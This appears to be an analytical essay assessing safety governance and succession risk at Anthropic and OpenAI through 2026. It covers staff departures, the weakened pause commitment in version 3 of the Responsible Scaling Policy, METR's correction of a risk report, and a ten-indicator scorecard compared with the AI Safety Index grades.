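Mrinank Sharma's departure in February 2026 may have reduced Anthropic's safety capacity more than Jacob Coxon's in September, although Coxon's got far more attention. In his public letter, Sharma listed work he had contributed to, including defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism and one of the first safety cases, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Somebody now has to maintain those defenses and write such arguments. Anthropic had other people working on safeguards, and several may have been qualified to take over, but outsiders can't tell how many.

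Barrett reported that the resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic that month raised the question of whether commercial pressure was starting to outweigh safety commitments. Sharma's letter slightly supports the idea that it was. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, at the company and in society, but he gave no example that an assessor could investigate.

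No known safety task depended on Coxon, so on the available evidence his departure should leave every row of the company's coverage table unchanged.

#### Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

A change to Anthropic's rules the same month matters more than either resignation. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became dangerous before it had the necessary safeguards. It dropped that unconditional promise in version 3.0. TIME reported that the company would now commit to a delay only if it believed that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told the magazine that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping while its competitors carried on.

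His argument has some force, because a promise that a company would break under pressure doesn't protect anyone, and a pause by one cautious developer could leave the lead to a less cautious one. But the old promise was most useful in the situation the new text exempts, when Anthropic would lose its position by stopping. A future safety officer who wants a pause can no longer just point to the rule, but first has to convince her superiors that the company is ahead.

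Anthropic also used version 3 to introduce regular risk reports that outsiders could check. For example, METR compared the public August report with internal data and found that the report understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

Outsiders therefore have high-grade evidence of a weakness in Anthropic's reporting. Whoever wrote and approved the public version didn't correct it, and METR needed unusual access to show the problem. Anthropic gave METR that access and let it publish the conclusion, which counts in Anthropic's favor. An assessor would want to know whether anyone inside the company had objected to the wording before METR did, because anyone who had is doing an important safety task and may be the only one doing it.

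#### How much still depends on the founders

Founders have played a large part in nearly every major safety decision at Anthropic that outsiders know about. In the one publicly known change of Responsible Scaling Officer, one co-founder replaced another. Under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and that officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Dario Amodei offered evaluators access similar to an employee's and announced the November 2026 pause in releasing advanced models.

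The pause was a strong sign of will, and it came nine months after Anthropic weakened its written promise to pause. A rating based on documents would have fallen in February and might not have risen in November, although the company's actual behavior had become more cautious. If Amodei left, the policy could stay the same, but his successor might be much less willing to pause again.

If Amodei and Kaplan both left, Anthropic would still have its policy, its board, the trust and a large research staff. Its trained evaluators could presumably keep testing models. But it would have lost the two people who, at least until 2026, had the main role in proposing rule changes, and outsiders have never seen anyone else at the company stop an expensive launch. The trust might respond by choosing directors who cared about safety, but that would be slow, and there is no public record of the trust opposing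 the founders on a release.

OpenAI also depends on its chief executive, since its framework defines leadership as Altman or someone he designates. But OpenAI has already had to replace people in most of its senior safety posts. Anthropic has had much less turnover at the top, which is good for its present work but means that the people who would replace its leaders are largely untested.

### The two scorecards

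The table below fills in the ten indicators from public evidence up to early December 2026. "Unknown" means that an outsider can't give a fair score, not that the company has done badly.

| Indicator | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do each task | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sharing of new tests | Unknown | Unknown |
| Power to stop a release | 0.5, documented: an advisory group makes recommendations | 1, documented: an officer approves, but in a version since replaced |
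| Costly refusals | 0.5, stated: GPT-6.1 Astra under Jain | Unknown: the pause is public, the officer's part in it isn't |
| Security of the post | 0, documented: leadership appoints the advisory group, with no rule on dismissal | Unknown |
| Newcomer repeats an evaluation | Unknown | Unknown |
| Deputy runs a release review | 1, observed in use: reviews continued after Heidecke left | Unknown: the known handover was between founders, and the first stayed at the company |
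| Cover for empty posts | 0, observed in use: no public Head of Preparedness when GPT-5 came out | Unknown |
| Time to finish the tests | Unknown, though Robinson's account suggests a problem | Unknown |
| Control of staff and computing power | 0, stated: Superalignment's unmet promise in 2024 | Unknown |

Several of these scores are debatable. OpenAI gets only half credit for costly refusals because both its August slowdown and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra happened while Jain was in charge of safety. The grade is "stated" because the cancellation is public, but the claim that her office caused it comes from the company. The zero for computing power is based on anonymous sources from more than two years ago, and it should change if records show that the current safety teams get what they ask for.

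OpenAI's lowest known score is 0 in decision rights, succession and resources. Anthropic's only known score is a 1 for decision rights. Anthropic has no low scores mainly because outsiders can score only one of its ten indicators, compared with six for OpenAI, so comparing just those numbers would misleadingly suggest that Anthropic is far ahead. If the assessor counts only what somebody has observed or tested, OpenAI keeps two scores, a 1 and a 0, and Anthropic keeps none.

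Much of the extra information about OpenAI comes from its turnover. Repeated departures showed which posts it left empty and that a successor could run a release review. A company whose senior people stay can go years without producing either kind of evidence. Anthropic could produce the same evidence by running the succession tests while everyone is still there, so this is not a reason to want turnover.

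In a departure test, OpenAI now looks most exposed to the loss of Jain. Without her, the company would still have a leader for each danger and an advisory group to recommend whether to release a model. But the three leaders would lose the only person publicly known to oversee all their work, and Glaese, who also runs research, would probably choose or supervise her successor. The assessor should find out who stood in for Jain the last time she was away during a release.

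### Why the Index favors Anthropic

The AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability and OpenAI a C. The scorecard neither confirms nor refutes that gap, because it measures something different. The Index gives credit for legal structures that, if they worked as described, would limit a company's leaders. The scorecard gives no credit for Anthropic's trust until somebody has seen the trust use its powers when doing so meant giving something up.

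The companies' written whistleblowing policies are unlikely to explain the difference, since the two companies score almost the same on them. The reviewers probably gave more weight to Anthropic's ownership arrangements and to OpenAI's record of disputes with former employees. These are reasonable things to consider in a governance grade, but they don't show whether a safety officer who isn't a founder could stop a launch.

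The difference between a B and a C was already a poor guide to the two companies by December, because the institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. After that date, OpenAI merged safety with research, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and fired the three researchers. METR also corrected Anthropic's account of its research speed, and Anthropic paused its releases. Newer evidence could move either grade up or down.

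The Index is more useful for questions about current rules and ownership, which the scorecard mostly leaves out. Anthropic's B shouldn't reassure anyone yet about what would happen if senior people left. The company could change that with a few dated records. The most useful would show whether its Responsible Scaling Officer asked for the November pause before Amodei decided on it, and what Anthropic would have done if Amodei had said no.
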